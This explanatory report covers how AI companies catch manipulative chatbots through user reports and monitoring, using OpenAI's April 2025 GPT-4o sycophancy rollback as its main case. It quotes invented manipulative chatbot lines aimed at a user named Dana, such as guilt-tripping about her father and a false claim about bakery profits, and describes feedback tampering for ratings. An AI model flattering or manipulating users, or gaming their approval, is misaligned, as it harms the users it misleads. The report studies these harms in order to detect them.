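# How AI companies use monitoring and user reports to catch manipulative chatbots

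## What counts as manipulation by a chatbot, and how a report of it reaches the company

A chatbot is a computer program that answers messages in ordinary language. The best-known ones, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, run on large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text how to continue a conversation. People use them for office work and homework, and also ask them about money, illness and love. Companies test each model before release, but no test covers everything that millions of users will ask, so they keep watching afterwards, which is called post-deployment monitoring. They rely mainly on user reports, in which users tell the company or an outside body that something went wrong, and on their own examination of conversations.

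Manipulation is hard to catch through either monitoring or user reports. Here it means a chatbot manipulating the person using it, not a person using a chatbot to manipulate someone else, as when a scammer generates love letters.

### Manipulation and its neighbours

Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement, through deception, emotional pressure or a known weakness, rather than giving them reasons. No definition is generally accepted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups most accounts into three families, which treat manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure short of force. Each family has trouble explaining examples that fit another, such as peer pressure that involves no trickery or deception that involves no pressure. The philosopher Joel Rudinow's 1978 definition covers both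 examples by counting either deception or playing on a supposed weakness as manipulation.

AI developers use similar wording. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, describes manipulation as deliberately getting around or weakening a person's capacity to reason, whether by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Claude should behave, describes it as illegitimate influence that bypasses a person's "rational agency". Anthropic allows appeals to emotion if they are accurate and relevant.

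In an invented conversation, a hospital nurse named Dana tells a chatbot that she wants to resign on Friday and open a bakery. She has $12,000 in savings and spends $3,000 a month. Earlier she mentioned that her father always called her timid. The examples that follow change only one sentence of the chatbot's reply, to show what counts as manipulation.

Suppose the chatbot tells Dana, "Your savings cover four months, and a new shop may take longer than that to pay you, so you could try weekend markets first." This is honest persuasion because it pushes her towards a choice with a reason she can check and reject. If the chatbot says "Your savings cover six months", it has made a simple error. The mistake may mislead Dana and cost her money, but it is only bad arithmetic, which she could redo herself.

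Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. "You have a rare gift, and this bakery is going to thrive" is an example, because the chatbot has no information about Dana's baking. The Decoder reported that OpenAI wants its models to be a "firm sounding board" instead of "a sponge that doles out praise". Sycophancy and manipulation overlap but are not the same, since flattery about something like a birthday poem may change nothing in the user's life. The chatbot's flattery of Dana is also manipulation because it exploits her wish to prove her father wrong, days before she resigns.

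Deception requires more than a false statement. Telling Dana that "Nearly every new bakery makes a profit within three months" is deceptive if the system has better information and makes the claim because it keeps her enthusiastic. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) treats deception as a special case of manipulation, because manipulation doesn't require false beliefs. Its example is a person who tries to keep someone off a plane by talking about real, recent crashes. In Dana's conversation, an equivalent might be "If you are still at the hospital on Monday, your father was right about you." This is the clearest manipulation of these examples, though a fact-checker would find little in it to correct.

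A report can be hard to judge because the same sentence, such as the claim about bakery profits, could be deception or a mistake. Carroll and colleagues suggest speaking of intent when a system's behaviour comes from something like planning towards an objective, but they concede that researchers have not agreed on how to measure intent. A company can at least compare many conversations. Error is the likelier explanation if the chatbot understates profits as often as it overstates them. But if the mistakes nearly always favour what the user already hopes, something in the training has probably encouraged them.

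Suppose instead that Dana resigned last week, after a year of advice, and tells the chatbot she just wants someone to be pleased for her. Replying "Congratulations, you worked hard for this" would hardly count as manipulation under the companies' own rules. Anthropic exempts statements that both sides understand are not sincere claims, such as role-play the user has requested. It also offers a rule of thumb that influence is suspect if the person would be upset to learn of it, and Dana would not be upset to learn that the chatbot was being nice at her request. The October 2025 edition of the Model Spec, OpenAI's rulebook for model behaviour, limits the warmth itself (OpenAI, 2025). It says models should affirm what a user feels without affirming an unfounded belief. They may answer kindly when a user confesses romantic feelings, but OpenAI lists a reply that includes "I see you like they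 never could" as a violation. By that standard "Congratulations" is acceptable, but adding "and don't let your sister's spreadsheets spoil it" would come closer to a violation.

A user who asks a chatbot for agreement every night for three months is a harder case, because she wanted each individual reply. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with Claude, argues that deferring to an AI is not harmful in itself but becomes harmful when it leaves people with distorted beliefs, or with value judgements and actions that do not reflect their own values. That seems the right criterion, but a reviewer can rarely apply it from one transcript, and privacy restrictions limited even this study to single conversations.

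### Why users miss it

Users may not report manipulation as they would a crash or an insult, because it often works only as long as they don't notice it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes manipulation as influencing someone without their full awareness or understanding, and *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) adds that the most dangerous and effective kinds leave people unsure how or why their judgement is shifting. If Dana resigns because of the remark about her father, she will probably think she made up her own mind, and she may even be grateful.

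Some manipulation, such as guilt trips and nagging, is easy to notice, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises as an objection to theories that all manipulation is covert. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish harm in the process (the attempt to subvert someone's reasoning) from harm in the outcome (a belief or action against that person's interests). Users who see through an attempt can report the process, but those who have suffered the outcome may not know there is anything to report. User reports are therefore likely to overrepresent clumsy pressure and failed attempts, and to underrepresent manipulation that worked.

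Users sometimes recognize a chatbot's influence only later. Sharma and colleagues found users who had sent personal messages that Claude drafted and then regretted it, with phrases like "it wasn't me". A company also can't rely on simply asking people whether the chatbot influenced them. Carroll and colleagues warn that people may misunderstand how a system works, and that the question itself can prompt a yes. Experiments are a better way to learn how often people notice, because the researchers know what the chatbot was trying to do.

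### From the user to the fix

A report has to get through seven steps before it leads to a working fix.

1. The user notices that something is wrong.
2. The user decides to report it, which takes effort and, for an intimate conversation, a willingness to let strangers read it.
3. The user finds a channel, such as a thumbs-down button, a form or a support address.
4. The company sorts the report. This is triage: staff or software group incoming reports by type and urgency and send each to someone who can act.
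5. Staff confirm the behaviour. A chatbot can give different replies to the same message, so they need to rerun the conversation many times and look for the pattern elsewhere.
6. The company changes something. It can retrain the model, go back to an older version, alter the product around it, or edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives ahead of a conversation.
7. Staff check that the change worked and broke nothing else.

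The company may then tell the user what it did. It can fix the problem without doing so, but a user who hears nothing might be less willing to report again.

Count as a "case" one conversation in which manipulation occurred. The share of cases that end in a fix by this route is the product of the probabilities at each step, each one conditional on the steps before it:

P(fix) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × … × P(7 | 1 to 6)

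P(2 | 1) is the probability that a user who notices the manipulation decides to report it. Because no factor can exceed 1, the product can't exceed its smallest factor. If, to use invented figures, 5% of users notice and each of the other six steps succeeds 90% of the time, the product is 0.05 × 0.9⁶, or about 2.7%. Perfecting all six of the other steps would raise it only to 5%, while doubling the share of users who notice to 10%, with the other steps unchanged, would raise it to about 5.3%.

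The share of investigated reports that a company confirms does not measure under-reporting, which is the gap between the cases that occur and the cases that anyone reports. If a company confirms 90% of the reports it investigates, that figure describes only cases that somebody noticed and reported, which are likely to be the more blatant ones. It is not enough to show that the company's process is sound.

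Even a low reporting rate can be enough when the same fault appears in many conversations, because one good report can lead to a change that protects everyone. If each case has a chance r of producing a report that reaches the right team, and the cases are independent, the chance of at least one such report from n cases is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. If r is one in a thousand and there are 10,000 cases, the company can expect about ten reports and will almost certainly get at least one. However, staff may not recognise ten complaints as a pattern when they are mixed in with complaints about everything else. If nobody notices a kind of manipulation, r is zero and the company will get no reports of it, however many cases there are.

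### When the company looks for itself

A company that examines conversations directly can skip the user's three steps. Staff cannot read every conversation, so they usually need a classifier, a model that labels them, for example as showing manipulation or not. Three quantities describe how well this works. The base rate is the share of all conversations in which the behaviour occurs. Recall is the share of real cases that the method finds. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real.

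High precision is hard to achieve when the behaviour is rare. Sharma and colleagues looked for "disempowerment potential", their measure of how far a conversation risks distorting a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. It is related to manipulation but broader. The most common severe form appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Suppose manipulation occurred in one conversation in a thousand, and a company ran a classifier over a million conversations. With 90% recall, the classifier would find 900 of the 1,000 real cases. If it also wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless conversations, it would add 9,990 false alarms. Precision would be about 8%, so staff would read about twelve flagged conversations for each real case.

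Recall is even harder to measure, because it depends on how many cases the classifier missed. The direct method is to have people label a random sample of conversations, but at this base rate they would have to read around 100,000 to find 100 real cases. They would also disagree about some cases, possibly including Dana's nightly requests for agreement.

Companies also compare versions of a model through A/B tests, in which they give a new version to a random share of users and compare those users' behaviour and ratings with everyone else's. OpenAI's tests look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers side by side, and patterns of use, according to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Because users are assigned at random, such a test gives good evidence that the new version caused a difference. But none of those measures distinguishes users the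 chatbot helped from users it flattered, and OpenAI had to withdraw a sycophantic update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 despite good A/B results.

### Feedback as an alarm and as a reward

Thumbs data, which consists of users' ratings and the conversations they rated, has two different uses. One is to alert staff to problems. According to OpenAI, a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Staff use clusters of them to decide where to look, and a person then decides what the ratings mean and how to respond.

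The other use is as a reward signal, a score used to train the model. The model generates several responses to a prompt, and the training software scores each one. The software then slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Over many repetitions, these adjustments change the model's behavior. Users cannot rate every practice answer, so companies often train a preference model to predict which answer people would prefer, and use its predictions as the score.

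Training normally uses several reward signals, and its effect depends heavily on their relative weights. Suppose there are only two, accuracy and user approval, each scored from 0 to 1. The sentence about Dana's rare gift gets 0.4 for accuracy and 0.9 for approval, while the advice about weekend markets gets 0.8 and 0.5. If accuracy has 80% of the weight, the advice scores 0.74 overall and the flattery 0.50. If accuracy has only 40%, the flattery scores higher, 0.70 to 0.62, and training makes it more common. OpenAI believes that a shift of this kind contributed to the GPT-4o trouble after the company added thumbs data as a reward signal.

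The harm from this blind spot therefore depends on whether the company uses ratings as an alarm or as a reward signal. If Dana gives the flattering reply a thumbs-up, a company using ratings as an alarm doesn't learn about the problem. If the company uses them as a reward signal, her approval trains the chatbot to flatter other people more. Carroll and colleagues call the extreme version feedback tampering, in which a system manipulates the user into giving feedback that raises its reward without benefiting the user. This happens without anyone designing it when manipulative replies earn better ratings and the system is trained on those ratings.

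Timing makes it worse because, as Sharma and colleagues note, most preference datasets capture what people want in the short term. Dana would press the button on Thursday night, months before the bakery's first accounts arrived.

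## What feedback forms, company policies and laws show about how reports are collected

Suppose Dana does notice that the remark about her father was unfair. She then has to decide whether the thumbs-down button under the message is the right place to report it, pick a category that fits, and accept whatever the company does with the conversation. How hard this is depends on the company's designers and lawyers, and to a smaller extent on legislators.

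There is little research on how well feedback forms work. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) examined them in partnership with the online marketplace eBay. They inspected existing products, asked eBay staff to rate some of the forms, and then watched users try their own prototype.

### What users find when they try to complain

The inspection covered 40 popular products with generative AI features. Eight had no dedicated feedback mechanism, among them Yelp's AI assistant and Walmart's customer service. The other 32 (80%) included ChatGPT, Claude, Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok and Meta AI. Frik and colleagues conclude that collecting feedback on AI features is becoming an industry norm, at least among the leaders. That seems fair for big companies, but the researchers chose products mostly by popularity and excluded those with no free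 version. The list doesn't include Character.AI or Replika, whose users talk to artificial companions, and the closest product on it is Snapchat's My AI. The 80% figure therefore can't be applied to the apps where users would be most vulnerable to emotional pressure.

For the ratings, 24 eBay employees, including designers, product managers, engineers and lawyers, watched recordings of the feedback forms in 12 products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. Each employee rated three products, so each product had six raters on average. The 11 criteria included how easily a user could find the form and whether it invited comments about bias or harm. In the user test, 13 American eBay customers each imagined a problem, such as a biased or offensive answer, and showed the researchers over Zoom how they would report it in the prototype, while thinking aloud.

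Every form that listed categories included the quality of the answer, such as its relevance, accuracy or tone. Only some included bias, offensive content or harm, and in some of those the user had to click again to see the option. Frik and colleagues warn that users may not realise the company wants to hear about such problems. The researchers' own checklist singled out safety or harm, bias, and accuracy, but not manipulation. Dana would struggle to choose any of these categories. The remark about her father isn't inaccurate, and she may not find it offensive. "Harmful" fits only if she already suspects that the remark is about to lose her a job.

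The wording of the labels added to the problem. Participants took "unsafe" to mean physical danger, and those who chose "harmful or unsafe" also chose "offensive or inappropriate". The researchers therefore recommend merging the labels into "offensive or biased" and "inappropriate or harmful". This is sensible for a shopping site because it keeps the list short and loses little, but on a chatbot it could hide manipulation such as warm flattery, which is neither offensive nor obviously inappropriate. When the researchers offered "misleading" as a replacement for "unrealistic", many participants thought it applied more widely and mattered more. That label would fit the false claim about bakery profits, but not a guilt trip.

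Participants with an unhelpful answer to report went straight to the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. In more serious scenarios, some skipped the buttons and looked for a report option in a menu or a link to customer support, especially if they thought the buttons only recorded a vote. Others wanted to tell the chatbot itself, because they expected a real exchange. The software treats such a complaint like any other message, so staff won't see it unless the company scans conversations for complaints.

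Some products have a second route for serious matters, but it can be hard to use. Legal complaints usually took more steps than other feedback, and some forms contained far too much text. Some menus listed both "Send Feedback" and "Report Violation", while others listed only "Report" without explaining what to report there. The test users doubted they could recognise a legal or privacy violation, so they were not confident choosing those labels. Someone who feels a chatbot has exploited her guilt would have to decide whether this was a problem of quality, safety or law before she could describe it.

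Frik and colleagues recommend keeping the thumb buttons as the main way to give feedback and adding a separate "Report a problem" option for people who think their complaint is too serious for a thumb rating. They suggest six to eight categories, with "Other" at the end and a text box for details. They also advise companies to keep the harm categories even if hardly anyone uses them. Removing categories based on usage alone would delete the options needed to report rare, serious cases.

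Most forms also tie a complaint to a single answer. Ways to comment on an entire chat are much rarer, which makes it harder to report manipulation that builds up over an evening. Each of the chatbot's replies to Dana, for example, might look harmless to someone who read only that reply.

Nearly all the forms invited negative feedback, but options for positive feedback were less common or less detailed, so a company often learns that a user liked an answer without learning why. About half of the test users thought a few ready-made reasons for praise would help, and their suggestions included "liked the tone" and "accurate and relevant text". Separating these two would help anyone looking for sycophancy. If a new model gained many more approvals for tone but none for accuracy, staff would at least have a reason to read some of the conversations.

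In most products, users who pressed a feedback button couldn't tell who would read their feedback, how much of the conversation went with it, or whether the company would train on it. If there was a privacy notice, it usually appeared only after the user had pressed the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and sometimes the product had already sent the vote by then. Several participants doubted that anyone would read or act on what they sent. They were more hopeful when the form had categories, because these suggested that someone sorted the answers and passed them to the right team.

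eBay had an interest in all this. It funded the work of two of the four authors and employs the other two, and it edited the manuscript to keep confidential information out. The outside researchers ran and analysed the user test themselves to limit bias. That test was small, and the participants were aged 36 to 70. Five of the 13 used eBay's AI features less than once a year, and they were all reacting to imagined problems with a shopping tool, which is a long way from confiding in a chatbot at midnight. The product inspection dates from March 2025, and companies have had time to change their forms since. The study is good evidence that these obstacles exist. It is no evidence of how many reports they cost, because the researchers were looking for design faults and did not count how many users press the button.

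### Reporting a reply in ChatGPT and Claude

OpenAI tells ChatGPT users to press the thumbs-down under a message, tap "Select an issue", choose "Safety or Legal concern" and follow the prompts. Users can also fill in a web form. To reach the option for serious problems in the chat, they must first press the icon that some of Frik and colleagues' participants passed over.

OpenAI describes both routes as ways to report content that may violate its Terms of Use or the law. A manipulative reply fits that description poorly. If the chatbot tells Dana that her sister doesn't understand her, that reply may break OpenAI's Model Spec, but the reporting instructions don't mention that document. A user who reads them could reasonably conclude that OpenAI isn't asking for complaints like hers.

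OpenAI names a Model Quality team that may review reported websites and other content, and may apply filters so that ChatGPT relies less on unreliable sources. Those filters address bad information and would do little about misplaced praise. OpenAI's instructions don't include the number of reports received or a target for how quickly staff read them. The company also looks for problems without waiting for user reports, using automated tools to check prompts, replies and uploads for material that may be harmful or break its Usage Policies, according to its *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*.

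People other than the user can report a ChatGPT conversation if the user shares a link to it. OpenAI said in an earlier help page, *How do I report harmful or illegal content in a shared link?*, that they could do so without signing in. Reports from other people could matter more for manipulation than for most faults, because a user's sister, for example, may notice manipulation that the user can't see. But the user has to share the link first, and she is least likely to do that when the chatbot has been turning her against her sister.

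Anthropic has changed how it asks people to report problems with Claude. In an earlier version of *Reporting Harmful or Illegal Content*, it named the thumbs-down as the way to reach its Trust and Safety team. More recently it has asked people to email safety issues with enough detail for staff to replicate them. It has a dedicated form for universal jailbreaks, which are tricks that reliably get past a model's safeguards, in this case to obtain information about biological threats. In a copy of its usage policy published by ConductAtlas, a website that annotates companies' terms, Anthropic still invites users to report outputs that are "potentially inaccurate, biased or harmful" by email or thumbs-down.

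Asking for this much detail is reasonable, but it makes work for the user, and manipulation is especially hard to replicate from a description. The remark about Dana's father works because of something she said much earlier. If an email quoted only the remark, it would look rude at worst to staff.

A thumbs rating avoids that problem because it includes the conversation. Anthropic says in *Is my data used for model training?* that it stores the entire related conversation for up to five years, whether the rating is positive or negative. It separates the feedback from the user's ID before using it and does not combine it with the user's other conversations. It may use the material for research, to study user behaviour, and to train its models. Anthropic says the same five-year limit applies to business customers' feedback. When its own classifiers flag a conversation as breaking the usage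 policy, Anthropic keeps it for up to two years.

The table sets the two chatbots side by side, using the companies' instructions and terms.

| | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Ways to report a reply | Thumbs-down, then "Safety or Legal concern"; web form | Thumbs-down; email for safety issues |
| Nearest label to "manipulative" | "Safety or Legal concern" | "Harmful" |
| What goes with a rating | Not specified in the reporting instructions | The entire related conversation, with custom styles and preferences |
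| Storage | Not specified in the reporting instructions | Up to five years |
| Use in training | OpenAI used thumbs data as a reward signal for a GPT-4o update in 2025 | Anthropic may train on it |
| Reply to the user | No reply promised for reports; support chat starts with a bot, and a person may join | Support chat starts with a bot; staff replies come in the chat and by email |

Both companies do answer people who contact customer support. OpenAI's *How can I contact support?* explains that a virtual assistant takes the first message and a human agent may join if it can't resolve the issue. At Anthropic, a bot called Fin passes questions that need further investigation to the support team, which replies in the same chat and by email. A user who wants an answer is therefore better off contacting support, though its staff mostly deal with accounts and billing and may not know what to do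 with a complaint about flattery.

Anthropic's privacy terms protect Dana, but they also limit what a reviewer can learn from her. If she presses the thumbs-down on three different nights, staff see three separate conversations with no sign that they came from one person. They can't look back over three months of nightly reassurance, and with her identity removed they have no obvious way to ask what she did next. Thumbs data is therefore poorly suited to catching dependence that develops slowly. The terms are probably still right for most users, who would be less willing to report an intimate conversation under their own name.

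Users may also misjudge what they are agreeing to. Anthropic has a setting for allowing or refusing training on chats, but feedback has separate terms, so someone who has refused may still hand over a conversation for training by rating it. Sharma and colleagues used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users in part of their study of Claude.

### Asking users to go looking for harm

A company can also recruit users to search for faults and give them a better form to fill in. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) built and tested a system for this in *WeAudit*. They tested it on biased pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion, so the results apply to manipulation only by analogy, but they indicate what people can notice with help and what that help requires.

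Forty-five students at an American university took part. After a ten-minute introduction to bias in AI images, they spent 40 minutes trying out prompts. They could compare the results of two prompts side by side, review what they had tried, read examples from experts, and see which topics other participants had reported. Students who found a problem answered questions on a report form about what they had observed, why it could be harmful and to whom, and what the images would look like if the problem were fixed. The suggested fix often made clear what had bothered the user, even if companies wouldn't necessarily adopt it.

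The students submitted 164 reports, and 74% compared the results of different prompts. One student thought the pictures of "Pakistani people" were fine until seeing them beside the pictures of "Indian people", which were of noticeably better quality. Others spotted a problem only when they scrolled back through their history. Deng and colleagues had no comparison group using an ordinary feedback form, so they can't show how many of these problems the students would have found with one. Still, it is plausible that some faults are hard to notice until two outputs are compared.

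The same may be true of some manipulation. Dana could give the chatbot her savings and monthly costs twice, once saying that she longs to leave the hospital and once that she would rather stay. If it were much more optimistic about the bakery the first time, she would have caught it telling her what she wanted to hear, and she would have something concrete to send. But she would have to suspect it first. The students, by contrast, knew they were looking for harm, and the pictures weren't meant to persuade them of anything.

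Investigation also takes time. The students took more than 12 minutes on average to submit their first report, and they tried about five sets of prompts for every report they sent. That is too much to expect of somebody who has just had an upsetting conversation, but it is reasonable for a paid panel or an organised event. Companies have run such events, including a contest mentioned by Deng and colleagues in which OpenAI invited feedback on problematic ChatGPT outputs.

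The problems students found depended partly on the examples they had seen. Students who read more of the expert examples reported more problems for each prompt they tried, a strong correlation (r = 0.77), though more motivated students may have done more of both. Students who read many examples also often submitted close variations on them. Of the 205 tags for the affected group, 37% were for race and 32% for gender, and more than half of the tags for the type of harm were for stereotyping. Some students tried neglected topics after seeing which ones others had overlooked, but the gap in coverage remained large. If a company showed its testers a few examples of guilt-tripping, they would presumably report many cases of guilt-tripping and few of flattery.

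Deng and colleagues also tried a form of triage by asking 84 online workers whether they could understand why the reporter found each result harmful. On average, about 80% said they could. Most of the disagreement came from unclear writing. But in a few cases, every member of the research team understood the harm and most of the workers did not, possibly because the student who wrote the report belonged to a group with few members among the workers. A company that sorted reports by majority vote could discard such reports. Reports of manipulation would be especially at risk of being discarded, since manipulation often exploits something personal that means little to a stranger.

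Ten people who evaluate generative AI at technology companies then reviewed the reports. They found them more useful than bare preferences because the students had explained their reasoning, and some wanted to add a severity scale. They also worried about volume and thought they would need software to make sense of large numbers of written reports. Several liked the idea of using other users' surprise to decide what to fix first. One said it showed which problems would cause a stir if posted on Twitter. That may be realistic, but it would give quiet, agreeable manipulation the lowest priority. The interviewees were judging how they might use such reports, and nobody tracked whether a report led to a change in a product.

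### Binding duties and official advice

Companies mostly collect reports this way by choice. The clearest legal duty that Frik and colleagues identify is in the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI to have a system for monitoring it after it goes on the market. They must actively and systematically collect, document and analyse relevant data for as long as the AI is in use. User reports could supply some of that data, as Frik and colleagues point out, but the monitoring duty does not itself require providers to offer a report button, let alone one for manipulation.

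A general-purpose chatbot does not automatically fall under this duty, because whether a system is high-risk under the Act depends mainly on its purpose, such as screening job applicants. The EU has also postponed the high-risk rules. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

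ConductAtlas also connects Anthropic's invitation to report harmful outputs with other rules, including the EU Digital Services Act's provisions on notices about illegal content. Those rules would do little to help Dana, because telling someone she has a rare gift for baking is not illegal.

Most of the rest is advice. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks throughout a system's life, so Frik and colleagues overstate its force when they refer at one point to NIST "mandates" for monitoring. Microsoft and Google have design guidelines that recommend gathering detailed feedback from users, but Frik and colleagues found these rather vague. Microsoft's, for instance, warn that people may not realise they can give feedback, but don't explain what sort of button or label would make it clear.

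NIST's most relevant publication, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), imposes no duties on anyone. The team, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops in April and May 2025 with more than 200 people from government, industry, universities and civil society. They sorted the results into gaps, obstacles and open questions. The paper mentions monitoring requirements in a White House budget office memorandum, but those apply to federal agencies' own use of AI, not to companies that offer chatbots to the public.

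### What monitoring experts told NIST

Workshop participants wanted to know how to monitor sycophancy and design that encourages people to treat a chatbot as human. Rao and colleagues list this among the gaps in understanding how users interact with AI. They suggest that researchers may have neglected these interactions, since questions about them made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the published research.

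One participant said that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys, or answer them only when they are unhappy. Flattery would rarely turn up in such answers, because it pleases users. Rao and colleagues add, citing Dai and colleagues, that people may not report a problem if reporting is too much trouble or if they don't know that they can. Another participant asked how to reduce the burden on users of checking whether a model is behaving properly, which the authors list as an open question.

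Participants also pointed out that it matters who is using a system, since the same behaviour is more serious if the user is a child or somebody in elder care. Companies that avoid collecting personal information know little about who their users are. Anthropic's handling of thumbs data involves the same tension. A reviewer who knew that Dana was about to resign would treat her conversation as urgent, but the privacy protections make that harder to know.

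Participants were unsure where to report problems with a model's behaviour, as opposed to ordinary security flaws. "AI incident" has no settled definition, public incident databases each use their own criteria, and there is no central body to receive reports. One participant complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. Such monitoring would probably miss a chatbot that makes a million people slightly too sure of themselves, because that is less likely to make the news than a chatbot that encourages a suicide.

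Rao and colleagues take up a related problem from Paeth and colleagues, who ask how an incident system can record harm that is spread over thousands of people and may be impossible to observe in any one of them. Sycophancy can cause this kind of harm. Suppose 100,000 users are considering quitting their jobs, and a chatbot's encouragement raises the share who quit too early from 2.0% to 2.2%. That would be 200 extra resignations, but nobody could tell which of the 2,200 people were the 200. Each of them might sincerely report that the chatbot had helped. Even with a better report form, a company would have to compare groups of users to see the effect.

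The experts also worried about what companies do with the information. Participants said companies have little incentive to report incidents to outsiders, and much of the relevant information is proprietary. Privacy law can also prevent companies from sharing logs. Monitoring costs money and needs qualified staff, and people may end up measuring whatever is easiest to measure. Some participants asked who is responsible for fixing a problem once monitoring finds it.

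Rao and colleagues took these comments from notes, kept the speakers anonymous, and did not test whether any particular complaint was correct. Their literature review stopped in June 2025, so it misses more than a year of work. The result is best read as a list of what people in the field found difficult in 2025. Some of the questions were strikingly basic, including what to monitor, how often, and who should do it.

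## Company case records: how GPT-4o's flattery was missed, then caught

Companies seldom publish what happened between the first complaint and the fix. OpenAI did so twice in spring 2025, after it withdrew the sycophantic update to GPT-4o, which was then ChatGPT's default model. The first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, is short and apologetic. The second, dated 2 May, goes through the launch checks one by one. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of them anonymous.

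### Six days in April

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. It expected users to find the change subtle, so it published little about what was new, but users noticed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that the idea "has potential". The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that by Saturday Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had admitted that the model "glazes too much", slang for flattery.

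Staff spent the weekend watching usage, internal signals and user feedback, and by Sunday they had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they edited the system prompt, which is quick to change but has less effect than retraining. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Free users had it by Tuesday morning, and Altman promised that paying users would get it later that day.

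OpenAI says that besides flattering users, the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Over a single weekend, it could have badly served a user like Dana, who was days from resigning.

The first fix came about two days after the release was complete, which is fast for a product recall. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and the faulty version had passed every formal check.

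### What each check found

The table follows OpenAI's second account, with the complaints as The Decoder and Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe them.

| Check | What it showed | How OpenAI weighed it |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests on fixed sets of prompts | Generally good results, but no launch test measured sycophancy | As a reason to launch |
| Expert testers | Some said the model "felt" slightly off | As a subjective worry, which the other results outweighed |
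| A/B test | The small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it | As the deciding evidence for launch |
| Thumbs data | Part of the favourable A/B result; OpenAI gives no separate figure | As launch evidence, and as a reward signal in training |
| Public complaints | Users objected to absurd, unearned praise | Alongside usage data and internal signals, in the decision to roll back |

OpenAI doesn't say how much thumbs-down ratings, staff observations, or posts on X each contributed to its decision to roll back the update, so it is hard to credit any one of them with catching the problem. Public complaints came first in the published record, from people who had recognised the flattery and found it ridiculous.

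The offline results were good because nobody had included a test for sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. Its safety tests could block a release, but they dealt mostly with malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. The company used its tests for deception more to track progress than to stop a launch. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that Anthropic had built a sycophancy test in 2022, so it was already possible to measure the fault.

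The two accounts of what the expert testers said don't quite match. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some testers were more worried about tone and style. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found the model too eager to prolong conversations and validate users. Three employees told them the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if that discussion never entered the formal test results. In that case, people inside the company had identified the fault, but the launch process had no way to record it as a reason to delay.

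### One bias, counted twice

OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users both as an added reward signal in training the April update and as one of the measures in the A/B test. If users tend to reward flattery, the training makes the model more flattering, and the higher ratings then look like an improvement in the test.

A simple model shows why the test could not correct the training. Let Δq be the change in how much the model really helps users, Δf the change in how much it flatters them, and β the extent to which users reward flattery. The change in measured approval is then:

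ΔA = Δq + βΔf

Suppose, with invented figures, that usefulness falls by 2 points, flattery rises by 10, and β is 0.5. Approval then changes by −2 + (0.5 × 10) = +3, and the worse model wins the test. Adding more users would only make OpenAI more certain of the +3, because a larger sample reduces random error but not a bias that users share. To detect the loss in usefulness, the company needed a measure that doesn't rise with flattery. The expert testers provided one, so their hunches deserved more weight than such a small group would normally get.

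The choice among versions of the update was probably a third point at which users' approval could do harm. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers built many versions, kept the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores, and tested those on users. Four employees said that users preferred the answers of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. Picking the most popular of several candidates can favour the most flattering one even if nobody trains on ratings.

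In its first account, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and planned to give long-term satisfaction more weight. That should help with users who tire of praise after a week, but less with those who have come to rely on it. They may stay satisfied for months, and their daily visits would count as a success under the return-rate measure on which HH did better.

How much of the flattery came from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings is uncertain. In what it calls an "early assessment", OpenAI says the update combined changes to user feedback, memory and the freshness of the data, each of which looked beneficial alone but may have contributed. It believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write more confidently that staff traced the problem to putting too much weight on exchanges that users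 had liked. That mechanism is plausible, but neither account includes an experiment that removes one change at a time. Unlike this incident, simulated training on user ratings can isolate their effect.

OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems block future launches, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results were good. It also planned sycophancy tests and, for some updates, an opt-in trial before release. Volunteers for such a trial would not represent ordinary users, but that may be useful, because enthusiasts are most likely to notice a change in personality and complain about it.

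### Warnings before April

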